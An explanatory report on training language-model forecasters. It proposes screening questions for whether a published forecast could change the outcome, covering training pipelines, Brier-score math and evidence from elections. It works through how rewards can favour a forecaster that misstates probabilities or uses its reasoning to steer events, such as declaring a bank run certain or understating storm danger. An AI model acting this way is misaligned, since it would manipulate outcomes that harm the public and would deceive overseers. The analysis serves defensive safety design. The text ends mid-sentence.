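# Screening forecasting questions for whether a forecast could change the outcome

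## How forecasting questions become training data

Screening for influence is a proposed safeguard for training AI systems to predict world events. A screen is any procedure that flags a forecasting question before training begins if a forecast about the event could change the outcome. The proposal responds to a training method that spread in 2025 and 2026. Developers ask a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, about a future event, and the model, called a forecaster, gives a probability. Once the outcome is known, a program scores the answer, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

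The method is appealing because nobody has to write out good reasoning for the model to copy. But if people read a forecast and act on it, a forecaster can score well by influencing the event as well as by predicting it, and the score is the same either way. Whether this matters in practice depends largely on when the model makes its forecast and who sees it.

### From event to score

Many questions come from prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, or from forecasting sites such as Metaculus. Language models now write many more. Every question needs terms that set in advance what will count as an answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenForesight, a public training set built from news articles. One sample question is who would become prime minister of Ukraine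 by 17 July 2025. Its terms fix the date, name the Ukrainian parliament's official announcement as the source and require a full name. Recording the outcome under such terms is called resolution, and the recorded answer here was Yulia Svyrydenko.

The usual measure for forecasts on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 (Levy, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*).

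The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting what it actually believes. The proof is short. Suppose the forecaster believes that the event has probability p, and reports q. Its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right contains q, and it is zero when q equals p. With a belief of 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.25 for a report of 0.9, and 0.30 for a report of 1. Any exaggeration raises the expected score, which makes it worse.

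But the proof assumes that p stays fixed as q varies. That assumption can fail when, for example, a question asks whether a shaky bank will halt withdrawals this week and the bank's depositors read the forecast. A private forecast of 0.7, if correct, has an expected score of 0.21. If publishing a forecast of 0.95 frightened enough depositors to make 0.95 the true probability, the expected score would fall to about 0.05. The published forecast would be accurate and would score much better than the private one, because p(1 − p) shrinks as an event approaches certainty. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) includes a toy example in which people prevent the event if the forecast is above one half and let it happen otherwise, so no forecast is right once people have reacted to it.

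The answers to OpenForesight's questions are names or places, so Chandak and colleagues had to adapt the score. The model gives one answer and a probability q that the answer is right. Its reward is 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is 2pq − q², which again peaks at q = p. When this reward was used alone, the model answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence in about 40% of samples, because an unlikely answer earned little even when it was correct. Chandak and colleagues added a full point for a correct answer, and the share dropped to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so the expected reward for a given answer still peaks at q = p.

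Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, turns these scores into changes in the model. The usual algorithm in this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer with the average of its group. Say the model gives 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 to a question that resolves yes. The Brier scores are 0.64, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.01, with an average of 0.265. The algorithm then makes the reasoning that led to 0.9 more likely in future and the reasoning that led to 0.2 less likely, in proportion to each answer's distance from that average. (The standard version also divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Chandak and colleagues leave that step out because it can destabilise training.)

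A single question therefore often rewards a bad forecast. A model that gives probability 1 to a die landing on six will get the highest reward one time in six. Accurate probabilities score best only on average, over many questions. Levy tested how much this noise harms learning by taking school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and randomly replacing each answer with 100 or 0, using the original answer as the percentage chance of 100. In one run, the model learned nearly as well as it did from the exact answers, but in another that differed only in the random draws, it did little better than a model that got no useful data. This sensitivity to chance is one reason developers want thousands of questions and generate them automatically.

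### Training on events that are already over

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date and doesn't know what happened afterward. In retrospective training, developers ask the model to forecast events that happened after that date but before the training run, so they already have the answers when it makes its forecasts.

Most of the published work takes this route. Chandak and colleagues train mainly on news events up to April 2025, the month their base model, Qwen3, came out. The forecasting company Mantic described its version in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* in March 2026. Mantic trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on roughly 10,000 questions from August 2024 to December 2025 about whether an event would occur before a given date. It used a Brier reward and groups of eight answers, and search agents gathered background for each question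 beforehand. On unseen questions from a Metaculus tournament, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. That put it marginally ahead of the general-purpose models in Mantic's comparison, including Gemini 3 Pro.

The main attraction is speed, because nobody has to wait a year for an election before the model can learn from it. The main hazard is leakage, where some trace of the answer reaches the model along with the question, and developers work hard to prevent it. Chandak and colleagues let the model read only articles published at least a month before the resolution date. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let their model search the web during training, so they filter everything it finds, first with a list of blocked sites, then by date, and then with a second language model that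 looks for hints of the answer.

In retrospective training, the model's forecast cannot influence the event, because the outcome is already fixed. By the time the model outputs 0.95, the parliament has voted and the newspapers have printed the result. The forecast therefore cannot change p in the Brier calculation, and the proof of honesty holds. Other people's forecasts may well have affected the event at the time, since traders and politicians can both see a market price, but the model in training is not rewarded for that.

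Suppose a company publishes its forecaster's predictions in the spring and trains a successor on the same questions in the autumn. The successor's predictions come too late to influence the outcomes, but the predecessor's published predictions may already have done so. A successor that reasons like its predecessor would then do well on the questions whose outcomes were influenced. Neither Mantic nor Chandak and colleagues describe doing this, but a company could easily do it by accident because its own past questions are a convenient source of data.

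### Training on events still to come

In live training, the model makes a forecast first and receives its reward after the event. FutureWorld, a training environment from 2026, is the clearest working example. Each day it assembles 500 yes-or-no questions about events expected to resolve soon. At 20:00 the models search the web and make four forecasting attempts per question, which the system stores in full. The next evening it looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards (negative Brier scores) and updates the models' weights. A reply without a valid probability gets −1, the worst possible reward.

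Over five days of observation, FutureWorld discarded an average of about 36% of its questions because it could not retrieve an answer at the scheduled time. Three small open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, still generally became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days of training. The answers don't exist yet when the models search, so they can't leak, and developers don't need the elaborate precautions that retrospective training requires.

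The order of events in FutureWorld leaves room for a forecast to influence the outcome, but only if somebody sees the forecast first. FutureWorld releases a set of questions each day, and *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which used it as a benchmark, gives the number as 50. The training forecasts are stored until the outcomes are known, and neither Wei and colleagues nor FutureWorld's developers describe publishing them beforehand. There is no good reason to think that these forecasts have influenced any outcomes.

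The same loop becomes a concern when people see the forecasts. FutureWorld does not release its forecasts, but a company could use the same method while selling predictions to investors or ministries, rewarding its model according to how those predictions turned out. Some systems also learn before a question resolves. Milkyway, an agent built by Wei and colleagues, forecasts the same open question several times. Between attempts, an editing step compares its earlier forecasts with newer evidence and revises a short set of written instructions, without changing the model's weights. If Milkyway's forecasts were public, that evidence could include people's reactions to them.

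Screening questions for influence is most useful in live training and wherever developers reward a model on forecasts they have released. In a purely retrospective training set, it would mostly remove usable data.

### What developers filter out today

Developers already discard most of the questions they generate, so asking them to add one more test would not be unreasonable. OpenForesight gives the fullest account of the process. Chandak and colleagues started with 248,321 articles and had one language model, DeepSeek-v3, write three questions from each. A different model, Llama-4-Maverick, then did most of the filtering.

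| Stage in OpenForesight | Questions left | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from articles | 744,963 | 100% |
| Judged valid | 295,274 | 40% |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 | 21% |
| Answer leaks rewritten or dropped | 150,500 | 20% |
| Unsuitable answer types dropped | 62,279 | 8% |
| Resolving after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 | 7% |

A valid question had to be about the future, and both the question and its answer had to be based entirely on the source article. The answer also had to be definite and available by the article's publication date. Most questions that failed did so because the article did not clearly settle them. If several questions from one article passed, the model kept the best, favouring clear, unique answers and high relevance. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer in their own text, despite instructions to avoid this. The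 model rewrote those passages, and a plain text search then caught the leaks it had missed. The answer-type step, which removed questions with numerical answers, cut more than half of the remaining questions.

Chandak and colleagues also tested whether the filtering helped by training the same 8-billion-parameter model on three sets of questions. With 30,000 raw questions, the model got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to pick answers out of the question text. With 30,000 questions from after the leak-removal step, it improved. With 10,000 questions that had passed every filter, it improved more. The evidence that leaks do harm is much stronger than the evidence that the other filters help, because the 10,000 questions all came from a single outlet, *Forbes*, so the source changed along with the filtering.

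The result is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to screen questions, because it shows that training on a smaller, cleaner set can work better than training on a larger, dirtier one. But discarding questions can still hurt performance. In a separate test, Chandak and colleagues trained on subsets of OpenForesight of different sizes, and performance kept improving as the subsets grew.

FutureWorld needs a new batch of questions every day, so there is less time to select them. Language models apply three filters, keeping only questions that are resolvable, meaningful and safe to release. The system then sorts the remaining questions into subject areas by keyword, groups similar questions within each area, and draws one from each group, so that no single topic or set of near-duplicates dominates the day's training.

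The most demanding filters belong to FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose researchers wanted questions for testing forecasters rather than for training them. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, began with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles along with some company revenue forecasts. From these, agents with web access drafted 14,073 questions and gave each one precise terms. Four verifiers, each a separate agent with its own instructions, then examined every question:

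- A quality verifier judged whether more research and better judgement would lead to a better forecast. Only a rating of "great" was enough.
- An ambiguity verifier checked definitions, dates, thresholds and sources, again with "great" as the pass mark.
- A resolvability verifier judged whether an AI agent could look up the answer later, and had to reply "very certainly yes".
- A forecasting verifier gave its own probability, so that the researchers could drop trivial questions below 2% or above 98%. There were so few of these that they kept them all.

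After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions remained, a little under 11% of the drafts. Outside experts then reviewed 149 of them and accepted about three quarters. They rejected the others as trivial or uninteresting, or as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

Mantic says in the Thinking Machines post that it generated its 10,000 training questions with a pipeline similar to FutureSearch's, but it doesn't describe the individual filters or say how many questions it discarded. Afifi and colleagues filtered resolved Polymarket questions with simpler numerical rules. They required at least $5,000 of trading, a market price between 0.10 and 0.90 at the time of the forecast, and 7 to 90 days between forecast and resolution, which left 2,113 questions for training.

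### No test for influence

None of the filters that these developers describe tests whether a forecast could change the outcome, though a few could be mistaken for such a test. FutureWorld's safety filter, for example, removes sensitive or harmful questions. It might well remove a question about a run on a named bank because of the subject, but it would let through a harmless question about what an executive will say in public. FutureWorld's daily benchmark includes a question about which words Google will use on its next earnings call. The people who decide what to say on the call could read a forecast beforehand and choose their words to match or contradict it.

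The instructions for FutureSearch's verifiers are published in full. The ambiguity verifier has to consider whether a technicality could make a question resolve against its spirit. The forecasting verifier has to consider the incentives and power of influential people, such as Vladimir Putin. This is probably the closest the instructions come to addressing whether a forecast could change the outcome, since a person who controls an event could read a forecast and act differently. But the verifier's task is to reach a better probability, and it is not told to reject the question. The quality verifier's instructions use a contested election as a model of a good question because a forecaster has to work hard to interpret the polls, even though voters and candidates also read forecasts and could change the result.

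Bosse and colleagues also list in a table the qualities they think forecasting questions should have. The main ones for single questions are that they resolve unambiguously and in reasonable time, reward skill, and do not have near-certain answers. Interest and relevance to decisions are secondary. For sets of questions, the table adds qualities such as size, diversity, suitable difficulty and independent outcomes, meaning that one question's outcome should not be correlated with another's. The table does not include independence between an outcome and the forecasts people make about it.

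As a result, questions can pass whether or not a forecast could affect their outcomes. FutureSearch's final set includes one on whether the Sun will produce at least three X-class flares, the most powerful kind, before the end of 2025, and another on whether Coco Gauff will be named the women's tennis tour's player of the year. A forecast can't affect solar flares, but it could affect the award because the people who choose the winner might read it.

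Some existing filters may favor questions whose outcomes a forecast could change. Afifi and colleagues keep events that market prices suggest are undecided, and FutureSearch's question writers aim for probabilities between 30% and 70%. Both choices are sensible because a forecaster learns little from questions whose answers are nearly certain. But nearly settled events are also hard to influence, so a preference for open questions keeps the ones that a forecast could affect. None of these papers measures how strong this effect is.

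None of these developers had a pressing need for the test, so it would be unfair to call them negligent. OpenForesight, Mantic's training set and the one from Afifi and colleagues are all retrospective, FutureSearch built its questions for evaluation, and FutureWorld keeps its forecasts in storage. The finding covers only these five pipelines, and a company that trains forecasters privately may do something different.

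Two projects avoid the problem in another way, apparently without intending to. In Levy's most successful experiment, the model trained on the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume, and most of its reward depended on how closely it matched the current market price. The events were still open, but the price was already set when the model answered, so the model had nothing to gain from changing what happened next. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) drop outcomes from the reward altogether, objecting that they arrive late and often reward bad reasoning that got lucky. Instead, a second language model grades the forecaster's searches, its handling of evidence and its reasons for each probability, and is not told how the event turned out. The forecaster therefore gets no extra reward when its prediction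 comes true, even if it helped cause the event.

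## What makes a question influenceable

A question is influenceable if the event would have a different probability after a published forecast of 0.9 than after one of 0.1, with everything else the same up to the moment of release. Developers testing for influence do better to estimate the size of this difference than to ask whether a forecast could change the outcome, because people can imagine a way for a forecast to affect almost anything.

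A question is influenceable if P(outcome | do(forecast = p)) changes with p. The "do" notation comes from causal inference and means that someone sets the forecast to p, as in an experiment, instead of letting the forecaster arrive at p in the normal way. Rain follows a 90% forecast far more often than a 10% forecast, so P(rain | forecast = p) rises steeply with p. But if someone picked the published forecast at random, it would rain just as often after a 90% forecast as after a 10% forecast. P(rain | do(forecast = p)) is therefore the same for every p, and the question is not influenceable.

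Machine-learning researchers call this kind of dependence outcome performativity. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) defines it as an outcome's causal dependence on both the facts of a case and the prediction about it, and gives insolvency as an example. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) writes the same idea in do-notation. Its running example is a lender that charges higher interest to people it predicts will default, which makes them more likely to default.

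The exact opposite also has a name. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call a target forecast-invariant if its probabilities are the same whatever the forecaster says. Their definition also covers targets that become invariant once some further fact is given. A forecast of rising Covid-19 cases may lead a government to impose social distancing, which then reduces cases. If the forecast has no other effect, the number of cases given the government's decision is forecast-invariant, even though the number of cases overall is not. (This is why conditional forecasts are one suggested use for flagged questions.)

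For most questions about people, the forecast probably has at least some effect on the outcome, so a screen needs to measure how large that effect is. The influence slope, written a, is the change in the outcome's probability per unit change in the forecast. If raising the forecast from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the event's probability from 0.40 to 0.42, the slope is 0.2. The slope can vary along the forecast scale, and it can be negative.

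### Why the wording doesn't settle it

For the question "Will this bank halt withdrawals before Friday?", the slope is zero if the developer keeps the forecast in storage until Saturday, because the forecast can't affect the outcome, however fragile the bank is. If a hedge fund buys the forecast, the slope depends on what the fund does with it and whether depositors notice. If a newspaper prints the forecast, the slope could be large.

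Economists have used this distinction since 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani separated private predictions, which cannot affect the outcome, from public ones. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would change the activity it was about.

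Authority is harder to judge than reach. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, point out that a prediction can't fulfil itself until somebody treats it as credible, and that people do so for many reasons besides evidence. The forecaster may have an impressive reputation, other people may already rely on the prediction, or an office procedure may require staff to use it. A forecaster's slope on the same kind of question can therefore grow with its reputation. A developer who labelled bank questions harmless when the model was unknown would have to check them again once ministries subscribed to it.

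A forecast's influence also depends on the other forecasts people have seen. If every trader has already seen a market price of 0.7, a language model that also forecasts 0.7 will change few minds. The do-notation accounts for this by holding the other sources fixed and changing only the model's own forecast.

The time left before resolution limits what readers can do. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasters who kept to short horizons because new public health measures would have little time to affect the numbers. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular pace, is a long-horizon example. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that the semiconductor industry turned it into a shared roadmap, and that Gordon Moore came to regard it as more or less self-fulfilling. But more time doesn't always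 mean more influence, since voters may have forgotten a forecast made a year before an election.

A forecast can also affect the outcomes of other questions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of car navigation, where one driver's travel time depends on the routes the software recommends to everyone else. Similarly, a forecast of 0.9 that one bank will fail could frighten depositors at a neighbouring bank. A screen that examined each question separately would miss these effects.

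Whether a question is influenceable therefore depends partly on who sees the forecast, how it is released and how long remains until the question resolves. Anyone who screens questions before training has to assume some plan for releasing the forecasts, and the correct label may change with the plan.

### Properties that resemble influence

A forecast can influence an outcome only if it reaches people whose actions affect that outcome. A chief executive decides what to say on an earnings call, but a forecast she never hears about can't affect her choice. A forecast might start a bank run, even though no single depositor controls one. Control by one person still matters to a screener because the forecast then has to reach only that person.

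Traders can manipulate some outcomes to win their bets. A boxer who takes a bribe to lose will lose whatever chance of winning a forecaster gave him. An outcome can therefore be open to manipulation without depending on the forecast, although a published forecast may move prices and so change how much a bribe is worth.

A question may also rely on a source that somebody could alter, such as a web page that anyone can edit. This makes the question influenceable only if the forecast affects whether somebody makes the edit. A forecast that changes only the record still matters, because the training reward comes from the recorded answer. King and Mertens discuss software that predicts where crime will be high. The police send more patrols there and record more crime as a result, so a question about recorded crime is influenceable even if crime itself does not increase.

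Correlation is the hardest of these to rule out, because a forecaster's track record consists mostly of correlations. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that past data generally can't reveal the effect of predictions if the model always gives the same prediction in the same circumstances, because the data never show what would have happened under a different prediction. Deliberately adding randomness to the predictions would solve the problem, but few developers would want to publish randomly altered forecasts about a bank. Circumstances also change for reasons unrelated to the prediction, so someone who sees a bank weaken after a gloomy forecast can't easily tell whether the forecast caused it. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) models both kinds of change.

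### Direction, and the effect of the reasoning

A positive slope makes a forecast at least partly self-fulfilling, and a negative slope makes it self-defeating. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an example of each. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

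A screen should catch both self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts, but self-fulfilling ones are more likely to go unnoticed without it. King and Mertens stress that these produce no error signal, because the prediction turns out true and nobody has a reason to look for a mistake. Self-defeating forecasts make the forecaster look inaccurate, so somebody may investigate.

Language models also usually give reasons for their forecasts, and those reasons can themselves influence the outcome. Suppose two reports both give a bank a 0.3 chance of halting withdrawals. One contains only the number, while the other adds that most of the bank's deposits are uninsured and explains how quickly customers could move their money. The second report could do far more damage, although the forecast is the same.

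Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that a model affects the outcome only through its prediction. That is reasonable for a credit score, but not when a developer publishes the model's reasoning along with its forecast, because the text can also affect the outcome. The definition then has to become P(outcome | do(forecast = p, text = t)), and a single slope no longer describes the influence. A model could use the text to influence an event without misstating the event's probability. If the text raised the chance of a bank run from 0.3 to 0.9, an honest forecast of 0.9 would have a better expected Brier score (0.09) than an honest forecast of 0.3 without the text (0.21).

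### What the reward favours

Even with the reasoning left out, influence changes which number scores best. The following example is invented and uses the simplest possible response. Let the event's probability after a forecast of p be

b + a(p − b).

Reporting b leaves the probability at b, so that forecast is accurate. A forecast is a fixed point if it equals the outcome's probability after it has been given. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed in the 1950s that at least one fixed point exists whenever the probability responds continuously to the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why by plotting the outcome's probability against the forecast in a square. Any unbroken line from the left side to the right must touch the diagonal, where the two are equal. A response that jumps can skip the diagonal, as in a toy example from Boeken and colleagues, where people prevent the event whenever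 the forecast exceeds one half.

With the straight-line response, the expected Brier score is

b(1 − b) + a(1 − 2b)(p − b) + (1 − 2a)(p − b)².

When a is zero, the middle term vanishes and the best report is b, as usual. Otherwise, unless b is exactly one half, the middle term lets the forecaster gain by moving away from b. A small misstatement in the right direction loses some accuracy, but it also moves the event slightly towards certainty. The loss depends on the square of the misstatement and the gain is proportional to the misstatement itself, so for small enough misstatements the gain is larger.

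Suppose b is 0.3. With a slope of 0.1, the best report is 0.275, which improves the expected score from 0.21 to 0.2095. With a slope of 0.6, the squared term is negative, so the best report is either 0 or 1. Reporting 1 gives an expected score of 0.28 and reporting 0 gives 0.12, so the forecaster does best by calling the event impossible, even though it then has a 12% chance of happening.

| Influence slope (b = 0.3) | Best report | Event's probability afterwards | Expected Brier score |
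|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.338 | 0.289 | 0.208 |
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.210 |
| 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.298 | 0.2095 |
| 0.2 | 0.233 | 0.287 | 0.207 |
| 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.255 | 0.201 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.120 |

Weak influence moves the best forecast slightly, and strong influence pushes it to an extreme. The gain from weak influence, 0.0005, is so small compared with the noise in individual scores that training might never find it, but a gain of 0.09 would be much harder to miss. The best forecast reaches zero at a slope of 2b/(1 + 2b), so less likely events need a smaller slope, about 0.17 when b = 0.1. When b is above one half, the best forecast moves towards 1 instead.

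Chan (2022) studied the same straight-line response in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, calling it "drift", and his general formula also gives 0.275 for these numbers. He proves that under any strictly proper scoring rule, reporting b fails to maximise the expected reward unless b is 0, 0.5 or 1. He also considers audits that penalise a forecaster more heavily the further its report is from the truth. Larger penalties bring the best report closer to b, but Chan concedes that it is unclear how to penalise an algorithm this way, and an auditor would need to know b.

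Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), allow the response to take almost any shape. They prove that under mild assumptions about how responses vary, the best report is almost never a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. They also show that, for a yes-or-no question and the Brier score, the gap between the best report and the event's resulting probability is at most the response's steepest slope times the report's distance from one half. In the invented example with a slope of 0.1, this limit is 0.1 × 0.225 = 0.0225, which equals the gap between the best report of 0.275 and the resulting probability of 0.2975.

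This gives a developer a rough way to choose a cut-off. The distance from one half can't exceed 0.5, so keeping the gap under one percentage point requires a slope of no more than 0.02. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, allows a slope of about 0.045 for the same tolerance, because its largest possible gap is about 0.22 times the slope. Under this score, certainty is never the best report while the outcome remains uncertain, because the penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite.

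But a forecast can have a large influence even when the gap is small. With b = 0.3 and a slope of 0.95, a forecast of 0 would lower the event's probability to 0.015. The forecast would look excellent even though it had itself made the event very unlikely.

A better scoring rule probably would not make screening unnecessary. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a scoring rule can bring the best report as close as desired to the probability it produces. But the rule must then penalise errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained this way might learn to be accurate only where the penalties are large. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors, even when the influence has a known limit. A rule that made every report accurate would still favour some fixed points over others.

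The training method matters as well as the scoring rule. An appendix to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* distinguishes two ways of learning from outcomes. If the developer treats each observed outcome as given and adjusts the forecast directly towards it, the adjustment ignores how the forecast influenced the event, so learning leads to fixed points under suitable conditions. Policy gradients instead try out different forecasts and reinforce those that scored well, so the forecaster is also rewarded for influencing the event.

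GRPO, the policy-gradient method that Afifi and colleagues combine with a Brier reward, seems to reward only a small part of a forecast's influence in live training, because all answers in a group are scored against the same real-world outcome. Suppose that b is 0.3 and the slope is 0.6, that the model answers 0.2 and 0.3, and that the developer publishes only the 0.2. The event's probability falls to 0.24. The published answer now has an expected score of 0.184, which is 0.026 better than the 0.21 that publishing 0.3 would have given. But the same fall also improves the expected score of the unpublished 0.3, to 0.186. GRPO compares answers within the group, where the published answer is only 0.002 better.

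That is a deduction from the formula, not an experimental result. It doesn't make live training safe, because the model could still settle on a harmful fixed point. A forecaster also regains the full benefit of influencing outcomes when a developer compares forecasters that faced different outcomes, for example by giving each version of a model its own questions and keeping the one with the best published record. According to the same appendix, a search over training settings can favour methods that influence events, even when the individual updates don't reward influence.

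Retrospective training doesn't reward a model for influencing outcomes, and Treutlein and Hudson argue in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that a model trained this way may never learn to steer events. If the model later adjusts its published forecasts to match what it believes will happen once they are published, it can settle only on a fixed point. If there are several fixed points, accidents of training may determine which one it settles on.

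### Five questions under the definition

Whether a magnitude 7 earthquake will strike Japan this year is a clear case of forecast-invariance. Regardless of who sees the forecast or how it is released, nothing people do in response will move the fault. But a forecast could affect whether the government orders an evacuation, even though a keyword filter might put both questions under "earthquakes".

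A single event can raise both influenceable and non-influenceable questions. A forecast can't change an approaching storm's path, but a frightening one can persuade people to leave, so a question about the death toll is influenceable and the forecast is probably self-defeating. The size of this effect depends on what the model's forecast adds to the official warnings residents have already heard.

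The reward can favour understating a danger. Suppose the chance of more than 50 deaths is 0.7 when the forecast is 0.7, and falls by 0.03 for each 0.1 added to the forecast. The best report under the Brier score is then about 0.66, because a milder warning makes more than 50 deaths slightly more likely and the outcome easier to predict. The effect is small, but it works against the purpose of warning people.

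A bank run is the standard example of strong influence. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of a run, which affects how its readers behave. The curve relating the published probability to the resulting probability of a run has three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The newspaper could publish any of the three and be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which it should print. The curve's slope is 0.4 at 0.1 and about 1.2 at 0.6, so publishing a number slightly above 0.6 raises the chance of a run by more than the overstatement.

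The fixed points at 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, but neither is the best report. A forecast of 1 has the lowest expected score on this curve, 0.054, because it produces a run with probability 0.946. The best reassuring forecast scores about 0.078. A forecaster that fully exploited this reward would therefore announce that a run was certain. The curve is made up, and real depositors may be calmer.

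In an election, even the direction of a forecast's effect is uncertain. Simon considered both bandwagon effects, where voters join the likely winner, and underdog effects, where they rally to the other side. In Chan's model, supporters of a near-certain winner stay at home. A candidate with an underlying chance of 0.8 keeps that chance if the published forecast is 0.5, but drops to about 0.69 if it is 0.8 and to 0.5 if it is 1. The slope of the candidate's chance against the forecast changes sign at a forecast of 0.5, so a screener who tried only two forecasts, one on each side of 0.5, could find no difference and wrongly pass the question.

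The closeness of the race matters as well. Moving 1% of the vote will rarely change the winner in a safe seat but could easily change it in a tight one. A question about turnout or the margin of victory could be influenceable in either kind of race.

In the last case, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call on 30 October 2025 by reciting "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". According to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), these words were part of an $84,000 betting market on what people would say during the call. Tangermann, in the news site Futurism, quotes Armstrong telling listeners that he had been tracking the market. One person controlled the outcome, knew about the bets in time and could act on them with almost no effort.

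Even so, the episode doesn't prove that the outcome depended on p. Armstrong may have just read out the list of words, and he might have done the same whether "Web3" stood at 10% or 90%. If so, the existence of the question changed the outcome but the forecast did not, P(outcome | do(forecast = p)) was flat, and a forecaster would have had nothing to gain by reporting a probability other than its true estimate. An executive who liked surprising traders might instead pick the words that traders thought least likely, which would make the slope negative. A screener can't tell from the question's wording which kind of executive is on the call, so a cautious one would flag the question anyway.

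## Evidence that published forecasts change events

To change an event, a published forecast has to change what people believe, then what they do, and then the result. Researchers have often measured the effect of forecasts on beliefs and occasionally the effect on actions, but almost never the effect on results, which is what the influence slope describes. Anyone who labels questions for a screen therefore has to use judgement to estimate at least that last effect.

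### Elections

In 1954 the political scientist Herbert Simon asked whether a pollster could publish a forecast of a candidate's vote share that would still be right after voters reacted to it. A pollster who understands the reaction can adjust the forecast before publishing it, but the adjustment also changes the reaction. Simon proved that there is at least one fixed point, a forecast that matches the vote after publication, that leaves the winner unchanged. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, a collection of cases on the forum LessWrong, quotes Simon on this result and on the possibility that there may be other fixed points where the winner is the candidate who would have lost without the forecast.

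Suppose a candidate would get 48% of the vote with no forecast. If publishing a forecast of 46% would lose the candidate two points and publishing a forecast of 53% would gain five, either forecast would be accurate, but the candidate would lose after the first and win after the second. Simon showed that this can happen, but his argument includes no data on whether voters behave this way.

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Projecting Confidence* (2020). In the first, 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center panel read a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Those who read that their candidate would get 55% of the vote expected a vote share of 56.5% on average. Those who read that their candidate had an 87% chance of winning, an equivalent forecast, expected 64.6%. The format of the forecast changed people's beliefs about the result, but about 93% in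 each group said they would vote.

In the second experiment, 1,171 people each started with $15 and played five rounds on one of two teams. Voting cost $1 and raised the team's chance of winning, a win paid $2, and a loss cost $2. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a probability of victory that the researchers had picked at random. A forecast 20 points away from even odds lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and one 40 points away lowered it by 6.9 points. Projected vote shares, also random, had no detectable effect. Because the researchers set the forecasts, the experiment is a fair test of how do(forecast = p) affects behaviour. Its main weakness is that paying a dollar in an online game is a poor substitute for queuing at a polling station.

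Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, said that the paper shouldn't have been published, because people who see probabilities are underconfident. The first experiment supports him on underconfidence, since people who saw the 87% forecast put the chance of victory at only 69.9%. But they also expected a landslide, which may be what keeps people at home. Gelman (2020) reviewed the dispute in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* and sided mostly with Westwood and colleagues on beliefs, but wrote that he didn't know whether forecasts can swing an election. Oleg Urminsky, who ran similar studies with Lucy Shen, replied that their four samples, 854 people in all, showed no significant effect on voting intentions (p = 0.13). That result is weak evidence of no effect, because an effect is hard to detect in surveys where nearly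 everyone says they will vote.

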